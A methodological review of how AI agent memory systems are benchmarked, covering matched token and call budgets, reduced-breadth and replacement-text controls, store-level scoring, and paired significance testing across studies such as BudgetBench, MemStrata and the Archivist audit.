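None of the four existing systems (Graphiti, LangMem, Mem0 and Cognee) matched raw-message retrieval in any column, so a weak answerer or too few items is unlikely to explain their low scores. Raw retrieval's lead over Graphiti did grow with the number of items, from 0.054 with three to 0.132 with ten.

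In the third sweep, GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini as the model that extracts Graphiti's memories. The average score fell from 0.235 to 0.199. Scores improved only on questions about who had said something, by 0.105, or two of 19 questions. Owolabi concludes that these systems are limited by how they store and index memories, not by the quality of extraction.

The evidence for this is thin. The sweep covers one system and two models from one developer, and Zhou and colleagues found that Mem0 could gain 11.5 points from a different writer. Random variation may also be considerable. For Graphiti with its usual extractor, Owolabi gives a per-group average of 0.230 in one place and 0.270 in another, apparently for the same 174 questions. That 0.040 difference is about two-thirds of the 0.063 drop in the same measure when the extractor changed.

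Subject-Mem, which Owolabi built for the study, is a better test of how changing what is written to memory affects scores. It uses the same kind of vector store, embedding model and number of items as raw retrieval, but a model first extracts facts and files each one under the person the fact describes. If Nadia writes that Rafe always goes to the pub after long runs, the fact is filed under Rafe. On questions about who had expressed a view, Subject-Mem scored 0.78, while the four existing systems scored 0.25 to 0.46. Owolabi attributes the gain to filing by subject.

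Those four systems also search differently, so the comparison does not isolate the filing rule. The controlled comparison is with raw messages, which scored slightly higher than Subject-Mem on these questions (0.82) and overall (0.346 against 0.321). But Subject-Mem differs from raw messages in two ways: it extracts facts, and it files them by subject. Testing a version that files the same facts by speaker would show what the filing rule contributes.

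On the smaller set of questions, which of the two scores higher depends on the settings. Subject-Mem was slightly ahead with three items, and also when Gemini was the answering model. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so neither reversal is conclusive.

### When the agent writes

An agent can write its memories in one batch after a set of tasks or update them after each task. In *MemTools*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice alone affects success. Their software connects parts of different memory systems and lets the evaluator change the schedule without changing the parts. They tested Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which turns records of past tasks into reusable procedures, on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks. AWM succeeded in 40.30% of tasks when it wrote memories in one batch and 33.58% when it updated them after each task.

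Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole drop to timing. They do not give the number of tasks, but the percentages fit 54 and 45 successes out of 134. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the nine-task difference has a p-value of about 0.25. A paired test, which counts the tasks solved under only one schedule, might be more decisive. In another of their ALFWorld experiments, the score for AWM alone differed from the 40.30% by 8.2 points, so other settings may matter as much as the schedule.

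Even if the difference is real, it has two possible explanations. Frequent updates may damage the memory, for example by turning one unusual task into a general rule. Or the agent may have had little in memory to use during its first tasks. To tell these apart, an evaluator could freeze the memory at the end of the continuous run and have the agent attempt all the tasks again. If success rose to about 40%, the memory would be sound and the early tasks would explain the drop.

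MemTools also allows the reverse test, which keeps the writing method the same and changes the rest of the memory. When AWM's writing method used A-Mem's store and search instead of AWM's own, the agent succeeded in 43.28% of tasks, four more tasks than before.

### Scoring a store without an answerer

All these tests still judge the writing by the final answers. Bhargava and Barrento (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, score the store directly. They first fix everything that the score depends on: the history, the possible memories of each event, the storage cost of each memory, the pieces of evidence that future questions will need, and a storage budget. The writer may keep at most one version of each event. The value of a store X is

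F(X) = Σ wᵣ · min(1, Σ aᵤᵣ).

Here wᵣ is the importance of evidence r, and aᵤᵣ is the share of that evidence that memory u preserves. The inner sum runs over the memories in the store. Because of the limit of 1, a second copy of the same evidence adds nothing. The final score is F(X) divided by the highest value any store could reach within the budget.

Suppose a user says they have switched from vegetarian to pescatarian meals, and later says they like window seats. Their current diet has weight 2. The fact that they stopped eating vegetarian meals and their seat preference each have weight 1. The budget is nine words.

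| Possible memory | Cost in words | Evidence preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Is now pescatarian | 3 | Current diet |
| Now pescatarian, no longer vegetarian | 5 | Current diet and end of the old one |
| The full message about meals | 12 | Current diet and end of the old one |
| Prefers a window seat | 4 | Seat preference |

The best store keeps the second and fourth memories, which use nine words and have a total value of 4. A writer that keeps the first and fourth gets a value of 3, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75. The score doesn't involve an answering model, so a stronger one cannot make up for the missing evidence.

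Bhargava and Barrento used the method to test an update rule on 500 generated cases. They removed every memory that marks an older fact as out of date, then calculated the best store possible without them. It reached between 52% and 82% of the original maximum, depending on the budget. Because the calculation finds the best possible selection, the loss comes entirely from the missing type of memory. The size of the loss also depends on the design of the cases, which give credit for recording that a fact has expired. Such records would be worth much less in a history where little changes.

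Real systems write memories that are not on the evaluator's list, so Bhargava and Barrento add those memories, with their actual sizes, before calculating the maximum. They also calculate the best selection from the system's own memories alone. If a store scores poorly but this selection scores well, the system extracted useful information but used its space on the wrong items.

The method requires deciding in advance what future questions will need and which memories preserve it. For generated histories, a program supplies this information, but for natural conversations Bhargava and Barrento relied on labels from a language model. They excluded 13 of 100 such examples as ambiguous. The possible memories in the remaining 87 came only from sessions that contain the answer, so this test does not show whether a memory writer would select the same facts from among hundreds of irrelevant messages.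 A high score also does not guarantee that the system's search will find the memories or that the answering model will interpret them correctly.

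## Matching budgets and retrieving less

The nine-word budget in Bhargava and Barrento's example limits what a memory system may store. Systems can also differ in how much text they give the answerer, how often they search, and how much work they put into writing to memory. If a new system returns three times as much text as its rival and scores four points higher, it may have found better evidence or just shown the answerer more of the history. To tell these apart, an evaluator can set a matched budget, which limits all systems to the same amount of a stated resource. The evaluator can also run a reduced-breadth control, in which a system returns fewer items than usual, and check whether it still scores higher than its rival.

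### What a budget can limit

| Budget | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence tokens | The text the answerer reads for one question | The searching and writing that produced the text |
| Items | The number of memories or passages returned | The length of each item |
| Retrieval calls | The searches an agent makes for one question | The text each search returns, and any searching inside the memory software |
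| Storage | The text the system keeps | How the system searches it |
| Writing and updating | The model calls, time or money spent on building the memory | Everything that happens once a question arrives |

Setting the same *k* for every system does not equalise the amount of text the answerer receives. Suppose *k* = 10, and one system returns notes of 400 tokens each while another returns passages of 120 tokens each. The answerer receives 4,000 tokens from the first system and 1,200 from the second. Under a shared limit of 1,200 tokens, the first system could return only three notes, while a limit of 4,000 would let the second return 33 passages. A token limit still favours concise memories, as it should, because a system that uses fewer tokens per fact can return more facts.

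The same *k* can even mean different amounts of text within one system. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a raw-history baseline called RAW-RAG. It splits the history into chunks of 256 tokens, finds the 128 closest to the question by embedding, and has a reranking model choose the best 15. The chosen chunks averaged between 3,550 and 3,820 tokens in total on each of four benchmarks. After the software expanded chunks to complete messages and added dates and headers, the answerer received an average of 3,916 tokens on MemoryAgentBench, 4,779 on LoCoMo, 11,356 on LongMemEval and 11,986 on MEME, a benchmark about facts that change and depend on each other. An evaluator therefore needs to count the tokens in the finished prompt.

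The count also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. In *BUDGETBENCH*, Rao and Jaggi (2026) describe a testing protocol built around token limits. In an early trial, they counted tokens with an OpenAI tokenizer although a Qwen model read the prompts. Qwen's tokenizer counted only 5.5% more tokens on average. But when they recounted 89 prompts that their software had shortened to fit, 53 were over the 8,000-token limit and 65 were over the 16,000-token limit. When a method fills nearly all the available space, even a small counting error can push a prompt over the limit.

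### Ceilings and actual use

A token limit is a maximum, and a system may use much less. In one comparison on LongMemEval-S, *MemStrata* tests its own system, limited to 24,000 tokens of evidence, against Letta, another memory system, limited to 100,000. MemStrata used 23,335 tokens on average, and Letta used 23,878 on average and never more than 29,011. As the paper points out, MemStrata used only 2.3% fewer tokens, although its limit was 76% lower.

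This is a good comparison of evidence because actual use matched closely and the answering model, prompt and settings were identical. MemStrata's evidence led to 463 correct answers out of 500, compared with 438 for Letta's. In an older run that limited Letta to 8,000 tokens, its evidence led to only 387. Compared with that run, MemStrata would have led by 76 questions instead of 25. The older run may have differed in other ways, so the 51-question difference is only a rough measure of the extra text's effect.

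The same paper tests different ways of choosing evidence under the 24,000-token limit. MemStrata normally starts from a set of passages chosen by an earlier version of its search and adds to it. The other methods replace some or all of this procedure:

| Evidence given to the answerer | Average tokens | Correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| MemStrata | 23,335 | 463 |
| MemStrata without the starting set | 22,514 | 457 |
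| Embedding search only | 23,977 | 451 |
| Keyword search only (BM25) | 20,522 | 425 |
| Full history | 108,556 | 464 |

The full history produced one more correct answer than MemStrata but used 4.7 times as much text. Keyword search got 38 fewer right than MemStrata under the same limit, so the choice of passages mattered. Keyword search also used 12% less text, because it returns only passages that share a word with the question. Some of its shortfall could come from that unused space, and filling it with other passages would show how much. The 12-question gap between MemStrata and embedding search could be chance (p = 0.065).

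A fixed token limit is harder to work within as the history grows. In LongMemEval's larger version, which has the same questions, 24,000 tokens cover 1.6% of the history instead of 22%, and MemStrata's score fell from 463 to 427. It correctly answered 15 fewer questions that combine sessions and 14 fewer about dates or the order of events, but one more about something the user or the assistant had said in a single session. Anyone claiming that a system "needs only 24,000 tokens" should therefore report the length of the history and the type of question.

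### One cap for six systems

To test whether RAW-RAG's lead on MemoryAgentBench depended on the amount of text, Bao and colleagues limited each of six systems to 5,000 tokens of evidence. They saved the evidence each system normally returned and kept complete items from the top of the list until the next one would not fit. If the top item alone was too long, they cut it off at 5,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then answered from the shortened evidence.

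| System | Usual tokens | Tokens under the cap | Usual score | Score under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 3,916 | 3,916 | 48.32% | 48.32% |
| Mem0 | 3,573 | 1,961 | 45.27% | 44.74% |
| EMem | 2,638 | 1,418 | 38.44% | 37.60% |
| MemOS | – | – | 34.18% | 33.90% |
| EverMemOS | 15,395 | 4,161 | 36.49% | 33.73% |
| MemMachine | 26,297 | 4,479 | 35.53% | 31.64% |

RAW-RAG still scored highest, at 48.32%, and Mem0 was the best of the other five at 44.74%. The test did not include Memora, which scored 43.84% in the main experiments and came closest to RAW-RAG on this benchmark. It also used an earlier, hosted version of Mem0, which scored four points higher than the version in those experiments.

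The cap did not give the systems equal amounts of text. It never affected RAW-RAG, but it shortened Mem0's longest results and left Mem0 with half as many tokens as RAW-RAG on average. Another of Bao and colleagues' experiments helps here. They varied the number of chunks that RAW-RAG returned, with the same benchmark and answering model:

| Chunks returned | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
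| Score | 36.59% | 47.10% | 47.57% | 48.32% | 48.10% | 47.91% | 33.74% |

With five chunks, or roughly 1,300 tokens, RAW-RAG used less text than Mem0 did even under the cap and still scored higher, so extra text cannot explain its lead over Mem0. With sixty chunks, or roughly 15,700 tokens, it used close to EverMemOS's usual amount and led by 11 points.

At 120 chunks, or about 31,000 tokens, RAW-RAG instead scored slightly lower than MemMachine did with its usual 26,297 tokens. An evaluator who matched the two systems at that usual length might therefore have concluded that MemMachine was better, even though RAW-RAG would have been 17 points ahead with both at 5,000 tokens. The change in ranking may also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which seems to perform poorly with so much text in this test.

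Cutting saved evidence to fit a cap can be unfair to a system designed to return more text. The cap changed nearly all of EverMemOS's and MemMachine's results. Keeping the top of the list works well only if the system puts its most useful items there. The cut removes one end of the history if the system lists memories by date, and it may remove the supporting facts if the system begins with a long summary. Across all the systems, 1,479 of the 5,545 shortened results lost part of their first item.

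This unfairness was too small to explain the ranking. EverMemOS and MemMachine lost 2.8 and 3.9 points under the cap, but they had trailed RAW-RAG by about 12 and 13 points before it was applied. When scores are closer, the evaluator should give each system the limit before it searches and let its developers use a separate set of questions to choose the number and format of items. The test then measures what each system can do with 5,000 tokens, rather than how well it does when its usual output is cut.

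Bao and colleagues also applied the cap to RAW-RAG on other benchmarks, where they could meet it by no longer expanding chunks to complete messages. On LongMemEval, this removed 63.5% of the text and the score rose from 87.53% to 89.20%. On MEME, it removed 65.2% and the score fell from 39.30% to 38.21%. On LoCoMo, the score rose by 0.35 points, but 1,499 of the 1,540 questions had the same evidence as before, and they accounted for 0.28 points of the rise. Most of the rise therefore came from generating and grading the answers again, not from the cap.

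### Scores across a range of budgets

Testing a method at one input limit doesn't show how it performs at others. BudgetBench tests each method of choosing text at several limits on the input to one model call, and records how often the method exceeds the limit. Rao and Jaggi's largest test used the 500 evidence-only histories from LongMemEval, and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions.

| Method | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
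|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest messages | 38.0% | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| Search by embedding | 64.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Full history, where it fits | 97.9% | 88.5% | 73.4% |

Search scored 26.6 points higher than keeping the newest messages at a limit of 2,000 tokens, but only 3.6 points higher at 8,000. A paper that tested only one of these limits would mislead readers about how useful search is. Search's own score rose four points between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and did not rise after that, which helps a developer decide how much text to pay for.

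Each score in the full-history row covers a different set of questions, so the row doesn't show that the complete history is the best choice or that it gets worse with a larger budget. Of the 500 histories, 48 fit into 2,000 tokens, 157 into 4,000 and 417 into 8,000. Rao and Jaggi's software rejected the rest, and the percentages cover only those that fit. Questions with short histories are probably easier in this dataset, since a question that needs evidence from several sessions has a longer history. Raising the limit would therefore add harder questions to the average and lower the score.

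Counting the rejected prompts as wrong gives 9.4%, 27.8% and 61.2%. These figures measure how often an agent could answer correctly from the complete history within each limit, but they depend on the length of the histories as well as the quality of the answers. To compare full history with search on quality, the evaluator would need to score both on the same questions, such as the 48 whose histories fit into 2,000 tokens. The evaluator could instead run the full history without a limit on all 500 questions and report its much higher token count beside its score.

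### Limiting the number of searches

Agents that write their own queries can search repeatedly for one question, and each search adds time and text. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and the agent made no more than two memory calls. They kept the evidence for each LongMemEval question the same, added up to 400 irrelevant sessions, and matched the number of items each search returned.

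The table shows success rates with all 400 sessions added, under limits of two, three and five calls. HippoRAG and LiCoMemory both organise memories as graphs, but agents searched HippoRAG only once, so its score is the same under every limit.

| Agent's model | HippoRAG | LiCoMemory, 2 calls | LiCoMemory, 3 calls | LiCoMemory, 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 52.2% | 53.6% | 63.1% |
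| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 80.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

With the smallest model, HippoRAG led by six points when the limit was two calls, and LiCoMemory led by five points when the limit was five. The two larger models rarely needed the extra calls, so the limit made little difference to their results. A call limit therefore tests the agent's decision to stop searching as well as the memory system.

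Scores are easier to interpret when wrong answers are counted separately from excessive searching. With Mem0 and 400 added sessions, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 13% of questions and the larger Qwen3-32B on 7%. Qwen3-8B usually stayed within the two-call limit but gave a wrong answer (85.6% of questions). Qwen3-32B gave a wrong answer within the limit on 9.4% of questions and went over the limit on 83.6%. A developer would need to improve the evidence or its use for Qwen3-8B, and the agent's stopping rule for Qwen3-32B.

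Shao and colleagues applied the two-call limit after each run had finished, so agents could still make a third call. An agent that had the right answer after two calls but searched once more to confirm it counts as a failure. It might have answered correctly under a hard limit, so these success rates do not predict how the same agents would do if the software enforced one. The count also leaves out searches inside the memory software. A system that makes many internal searches for one request uses one call, the same as a system that looks up a single list.

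### Limiting storage and the cost of writing

A storage limit forces a system to decide what to keep before it knows the question. In *EMBER*, Li, Banerjee and Che (2026) tested this on LongMemEval by letting each system keep up to 8,192 tokens of the original text. When a question arrived, the system could search only what it had kept. Their system, EMBER, uses a model trained by reinforcement learning to choose excerpts and attach search terms to each one. The table shows how much of the labelled evidence each method kept, how much of it reached the answerer, and the resulting F1 score.

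| What the system can search | Evidence kept | Evidence reaching the answerer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no storage limit | 100% | 60.8% | 0.36 |
| Labelled evidence, chosen with the answer key | 100% | 83.7% | 0.45 |
| EMBER with a 14-billion-parameter writer | 32.2% | 31.1% | 0.30 |
| Excerpts chosen by a simple rule | 26.6% | 17.5% | 0.18 |
| Most recent text | 15.2% | 9.4% | 0.08 |
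| Random text | 6.1% | 4.3% | 0.04 |

Nearly all the labelled evidence fits within 8,192 tokens, so the difficulty is predicting what someone will ask, not the size of the limit. EMBER kept about a third of the evidence and found almost everything it kept. The simple rule kept almost as much, but only two-thirds of that reached the answerer. Better search therefore accounts for a good part of EMBER's advantage over the rule.

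The attached search terms probably helped with that search, and they do not count towards the 8,192 tokens. Li and colleagues limit only the text the answerer can read, and they report the size of the search terms separately. This is reasonable if the aim is to study which evidence survives. A claim about disk space or privacy would have to count everything the system keeps.

Budgets for writing memory are harder to match, because a system writes a history to memory once and can then answer many questions from it. In Wang's test, for example, writing to memory cost about 50 times as much with Mem0 as with raw-history retrieval, and the two systems answered about as many questions correctly. Bao and colleagues timed several systems on ten MEME histories and 110 questions. RAW-RAG took 50 seconds to prepare the histories and 256 seconds to run the searches for all the questions. Mem0 took 4,025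 seconds to prepare the histories and 118 seconds to run the searches.

A system that takes W seconds to write its memories and s seconds to search them for each question spends a total of W + n·s seconds on *n* questions. Mem0 saved 1.25 seconds per question here, so it would make up for its slower writing after about 3,200 questions, or 320 for each history. An assistant that searches its memory at every turn might recover the time, but a company whose users ask a few questions a month would never do so.

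Each new message takes time to write to memory. When Bao and colleagues fed one conversation of 1,710 messages into several systems, RAW-RAG took 20 minutes, or about 0.7 seconds per message, and Memora took 27 hours, or about 57 seconds per message. A user who expects the assistant to remember something said a moment ago would notice the difference even if both systems were equally accurate.

### Returning fewer items

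In a reduced-breadth control, the evaluator keeps the memory store, the ranking and the answering model the same, but gives the model only the top-ranked items. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, did this on 1,100 questions from BEAM. BM25 ranked the passages once for each question, and Qwen2.5-14B answered from the top 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 using a list of criteria.

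Retrieving three passages instead of ten reduced token use by 67.78% and lowered the average score by 5.45 points, from 48.88 to 43.43. Going from ten passages to twenty nearly doubled the tokens and added 2.39 points. Each additional thousand tokens added about 1.1 points between three and ten passages, and about 0.3 points between ten and twenty.

Retrieving three passages instead of ten lowered scores more on questions that needed more pieces of evidence. The score fell by 11.8 points on questions that combine sessions, 11.4 on requests for a summary, and 6.1 on questions that ask for a particular piece of information. A ranking can put one relevant passage near the top and leave other necessary ones outside the top three, so a system that does well on single facts with *k* = 3 may still cover a topic poorly.

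With three passages, the average score rose by 11.4 points on unanswerable questions and fell by 7.3 on answerable ones. Only about a tenth of the questions were unanswerable. If the share had been about 39%, the two effects would have cancelled out and the overall score would not have changed. The higher score on unanswerable questions may only mean that a model declines to answer more readily when it has less text, and Kim and Koch do not treat it as proof of more correct refusals. The evaluator should report the two kinds of question separately.

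Kim and Koch compared one ranking with itself, so they measured the value of extra passages but not the quality of the ranking. Measuring ranking quality requires running two systems at several values of *k*. *Madeleine* (Shi, 2026) provides such a comparison on LoCoMo-Plus, where the relevant memory often shares no words or topic with the user's remark. For example, someone might mention being exhausted by a new project months after saying that learning to say no had reduced their stress. The system, also called Madeleine, trains the embedding model to connect such remarks, using pairs of statements from invented lives. The training changes only how the system encodes the user's remark, not the stored messages or their embeddings.

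| Messages returned | Same embedding model, untrained | Madeleine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 52.4% | 12.7 |
| 5 | 47.4% | 53.8% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 49.9% | 53.3% | 3.4 |

Madeleine's score hardly changed as it returned more messages, while the untrained model's rose by ten points, so most of Madeleine's advantage was gone at ten messages. The untrained model often found the right message but ranked it too low. Madeleine ranked it first for 61.2% of the questions, compared with 41.1% for the untrained model. Madeleine's main benefit is therefore better ranking, which lets a developer send three messages instead of ten. Reporting only the three-message result would give the impression that Madeleine finds far more evidence than ordinary search can.

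However, a larger token budget does not always remove a ranking advantage. Shi also tested both embedding models in HyperMem, which normally gives the answerer about 7,800 tokens. Madeleine scored 66.6% and the untrained model 60.6%. Even with that budget, HyperMem has to select which episodes and facts to include, so better ranking can still change what the answerer receives.

In its released form, HyperMem scored 52.9%, about the same as Madeleine by itself with three messages and 375 tokens. Both gave the answerer the relevant evidence for roughly three-quarters of the questions. But HyperMem depended on its much larger token budget. Its score fell to 44.9% when Shi cut the evidence to 1,977 tokens, and to 9.5% at 541 tokens. The 9.5% probably makes its memory look worse than it is. A basic embedding search with an older model scored 21.9% with only 385 tokens, so a version of HyperMem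 designed for short prompts could presumably do better.

The way a lead changes with the number of items suggests different explanations:

| As both systems return more items | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The new system's lead shrinks | Better ranking. The older system also finds the evidence, but lower on its list. |
| The lead stays about the same | Better coverage, because the new system returns evidence that the older one lacks or never reaches. A format that is easier to read can look the same. |
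| The lead grows | The new system has useful evidence further down its list, or the older system's additional items add little. |
| Both scores fall | The answerer has trouble with the additional text. |

The lead of Feng and Fan's MemPursuit clearly came from better ranking, since it almost disappeared when both methods returned all 200 candidates. In Owolabi's tests, by contrast, the lead of raw-message retrieval over Graphiti grew when both retrieved ten items instead of three.

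These patterns are only suggestive, because a lead can also shrink when both scores approach the answerer's maximum. The evaluator can check the explanation directly by counting how often the right evidence appears in the first 3, 5 and 10 items. If the two systems have found the evidence equally often by the tenth item, coverage cannot explain any remaining lead. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with the same number of tokens from each system, since ten items from one may be much longer than ten from the other.

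### Replacing text instead of removing it

Cutting the retrieved passages from ten to three removes evidence and also shortens the prompt. These changes can have opposite effects, because the answering model loses information but has less irrelevant text to read. Replacing the removed passages with unrelated text of the same length keeps the prompt length the same, which separates the effect of losing evidence from the effect of a shorter prompt.

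Suppose an answerer scores 49% with ten retrieved passages, 44% with the best three, and 41% with the best three plus seven unrelated passages of equal length. Replacing the other seven passages with unrelated text lowers the score by eight points because the evidence in them is lost. Removing the unrelated text then raises it by three points because the prompt is shorter. Cutting from ten passages to three combines both effects, for a net loss of five points. In this example, a better selection of passages could both save tokens and raise the score. Kim and Koch's loss of 5.45 points may combine the same two effects, but their passage experiment has no run with unrelated text to separate them.

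A test can also replace everything the memory system returns with unrelated text, such as another person's memories. If the score stays as high, the gain did not come from relevant content. It may have come from the instructions around the memories, or from an answering model that guesses more readily when given text. The score difference between correct and unrelated memories estimates the value of the content, and the difference between unrelated memories and no memory estimates the effect of everything else. In Wang's experiment, 5,000 tokens of random passages scored only one point higher than no memory, so extra length alone explained almost none of retrieval's gain. For coding agents, agent-memory-bench includes a similar condition, with text that resembles project notes but contains no memories.

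The replacement text has to match the retrieved memories in format and style as well as length. If a system returns short dated notes, notes it wrote about another user are a closer match than random paragraphs from a novel. But they can also mislead the answering model. If the question asks how long the user's commute is, a note about someone else's commute may produce a confident wrong answer. The score could then fall below the score without memory, which would make the correct memories look more valuable than they are. Using random notes in one run and notes on the question's topic in another shows how much of the difference comes from this confusion.

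Kim and Koch use equal-length prompts in a separate experiment on which messages to keep. In a typical case, an assistant offers a shuttle, the user accepts "the offer in message 13", and the model must later report what the user chose. One policy keeps all the user's messages and the last three messages of any kind, while the other keeps only the most recent messages. Filler text, labelled as containing no facts, makes the two prompts equally long.

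Because length is the same, any difference must come from which messages the model sees and where they appear. Qwen2.5-14B did better with the user's messages when the user had stated a requirement directly, but worse when the user had accepted an earlier offer, because the policy could keep the acceptance and discard the offer. To test whether the missing offer was the problem, Kim and Koch restored it and compared the result with an equally long prompt that still lacked it. They also added a reminder to the full-history prompt that requirements persist until the user changes them, and compared it with an irrelevant note of the same length.

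## Judging errors, chance and sample size

Two memory systems use the same answering model, instructions and number of tokens. System A answers 416 of 500 questions correctly and system B answers 400. A's lead of 3.2 percentage points could be luck, because the model may answer the same question differently on another run, and another 500 questions might have suited B better. The lead could also come from the judge, which may have marked some answers wrongly.

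### Comparing answers question by question

The totals do not show which questions each system got right. Suppose the full results of this invented case are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 378 | 38 |
| A wrong | 22 | 62 |

The 440 questions on which the systems agree give no sign of which is better. The evidence is in the other 60, where A has 38 gains and 22 losses. McNemar's test treats these as coin tosses. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour B as A, and a split at least as uneven as 38 to 22 would occur with probability

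p = 2 · P(X ≥ 38), where X is the number of heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin.

This gives p = 0.052. A common approximation divides the squared difference between gains and losses by their sum (16²/60 = 4.27) and gives p = 0.039, so the result is significant at the 5% level under only one version of the test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a real case in which two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions and the p-values were 0.049 and 0.054.

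A paired interval shows how large the lead might be. With b gains and c losses on n questions, the average difference is d = (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √{[(b + c)/n − d²]/n}.

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 · SE, which here runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points, so the lead could be negligible or quite large.

A reader with only the two totals would have to treat them as separate samples and would get a much wider interval, from −1.6 to 8.0 points. Pairing narrows the interval because systems tend to get the same questions right or wrong, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains. But pairing requires both systems' results for every question, which many papers do not publish.

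### How large a difference a benchmark can detect

The size of a detectable lead depends on the number of questions and on how often the systems disagree. The table uses Kotawala's formula to give the true lead, in points, that a test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five:

| Share of questions with different results | 500 questions | 1,540 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
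| 12% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 6.2 | 3.6 |

In the invented case, the systems disagree on 12% of the questions, so a true lead of 3.2 points would need about 900 questions.

Some papers state a smaller detectable lead than their test can reliably find. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) compared extracted facts with raw-history retrieval on 1,985 LoCoMo questions. The two methods disagreed on 512 questions, of which extracted facts won 276 and lost 236, a lead of 2.0 points (p = 0.085). The paper gives 2.2 points as the smallest lead detectable with this many questions. But a lead of 2.2 points is only just significant, so the test would miss a true lead of that size about half the time. Detecting a true lead four times out of five requires it to be about 3.1 points.

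A non-significant difference therefore doesn't show that two systems are equal. Chanhnourack compared two answering models that scored 474 and 479 out of 500. The p-value was 0.42, but the interval ran from the lower-scoring model being three percentage points behind to it being one point ahead. To claim equality, an evaluator has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, and the whole interval has to fall within that limit. With a limit of two points, this result would not support a claim of equality, because the interval includes a three-point difference.

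Running each question several times also helps, but less than adding questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More repeats could never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. The evaluator should average the repeats for each question, since three runs of 500 questions are not 1,500 independent questions.

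### Questions about the same conversation

All these calculations assume the questions are independent. LoCoMo's 1,540 ordinary questions concern only ten conversations, so a memory system that confuses the two speakers in one of them may get many questions wrong at once. LongMemEval-S has one question per history, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) notes, so the assumption is more reasonable there.

Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points assuming the questions were independent and 1.34 points after grouping them by passage. Grouping roughly multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 154 questions per conversation, a correlation of only 0.02 doubles the standard error. LoCoMo's 1,540 questions would then give about as much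 precision as 380 independent ones.

In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is in the difference between the systems' scores. Edogun and colleagues' system scored between 56.4% and 73.2% on the ten conversations, and their baseline between 55.2% and 71.1%. Difficulty that affects both systems equally cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The confidence interval widens when one system leads by a lot in some conversations and trails in others.

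An evaluator can check this by reporting the lead in each conversation. If the systems were equally good, one of them would lead in at least nine of the ten conversations with probability 0.02, and in at least eight with probability 0.11. This check ignores the size of each lead, but it does not rely on having 1,540 independent observations.

### The Archivist audit

Chanhnourack's report is unusually open about these problems. It examines Chanhnourack's own memory software, Archivist, which produces the package of sessions, index and instructions described earlier for LongMemEval-S. The package holds up to 16 sessions per question, and about half the questions get the index.

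In the strongest configuration, Claude Opus answered and GPT-4o judged. Archivist got 479 questions right in one pass and 475 in another. Six answers changed from right to wrong between the passes, and two from wrong to right. When GPT-4o judged the same answers from the first pass again, three labels changed and the total became 478, which is also the published score of another memory system, Chronos. Archivist is therefore ahead, behind or level depending on the pass and the judging. A paired test is not possible because there are no question-level results for Chronos.

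Chanhnourack also gave the same evidence to other answerers:

| Answerer | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 479 and 475 |
| Grok 4.6, high reasoning effort | 476 and 474 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 |
| Grok 4.6, maximum effort | 461 and 465 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 93 |

The scores range from 93 to 479, but only from 436 to 479 without Nemotron, a small model. The models also differed in their test conditions as well as in ability. Each Opus call included about 60,000 characters of Chanhnourack's own instructions and notes and listed 122 tools, although the records show no use of the tools. Other models ran in software with different tools. Grok at maximum effort looked outside its prompt in 28 answers across its two passes, and one web search returned a public discussion that quoted the expected answer.

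The comparison between Archivist's full package, which scored 474, and its baseline sessions, which scored 454, is better controlled. Chanhnourack requested the same answerer, GPT-6.1 Sol, for both, with the same settings and judge. The full package had 23 gains and 3 losses relative to the baseline (p < 0.001). A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored them 471 and 454.

Nearly all the net gain was on questions about dates (122 right, up from 111) and questions that combine sessions (106, up from 98). The gain was also concentrated in the 34 questions where the baseline was missing at least one labelled session. Correct answers rose from 11 to 29 on those questions, but only from 443 to 445 on the other 466. Chanhnourack split the questions this way only after seeing the results.

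The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the test does not measure whether the package would help on new questions. Chanhnourack developed every part of Archivist on the same 500 questions and revised rules after inspecting particular failures, so the package may suit this set unusually well. The answerer's version is also uncertain, because the provider can change the model behind the label "GPT-6.1 Sol". The two runs took place within three hours, so a change between them is unlikely but possible. Pinning the model to a dated version would have ruled out a change, and a second run of each condition would have shown how much the 20-question gain varies.

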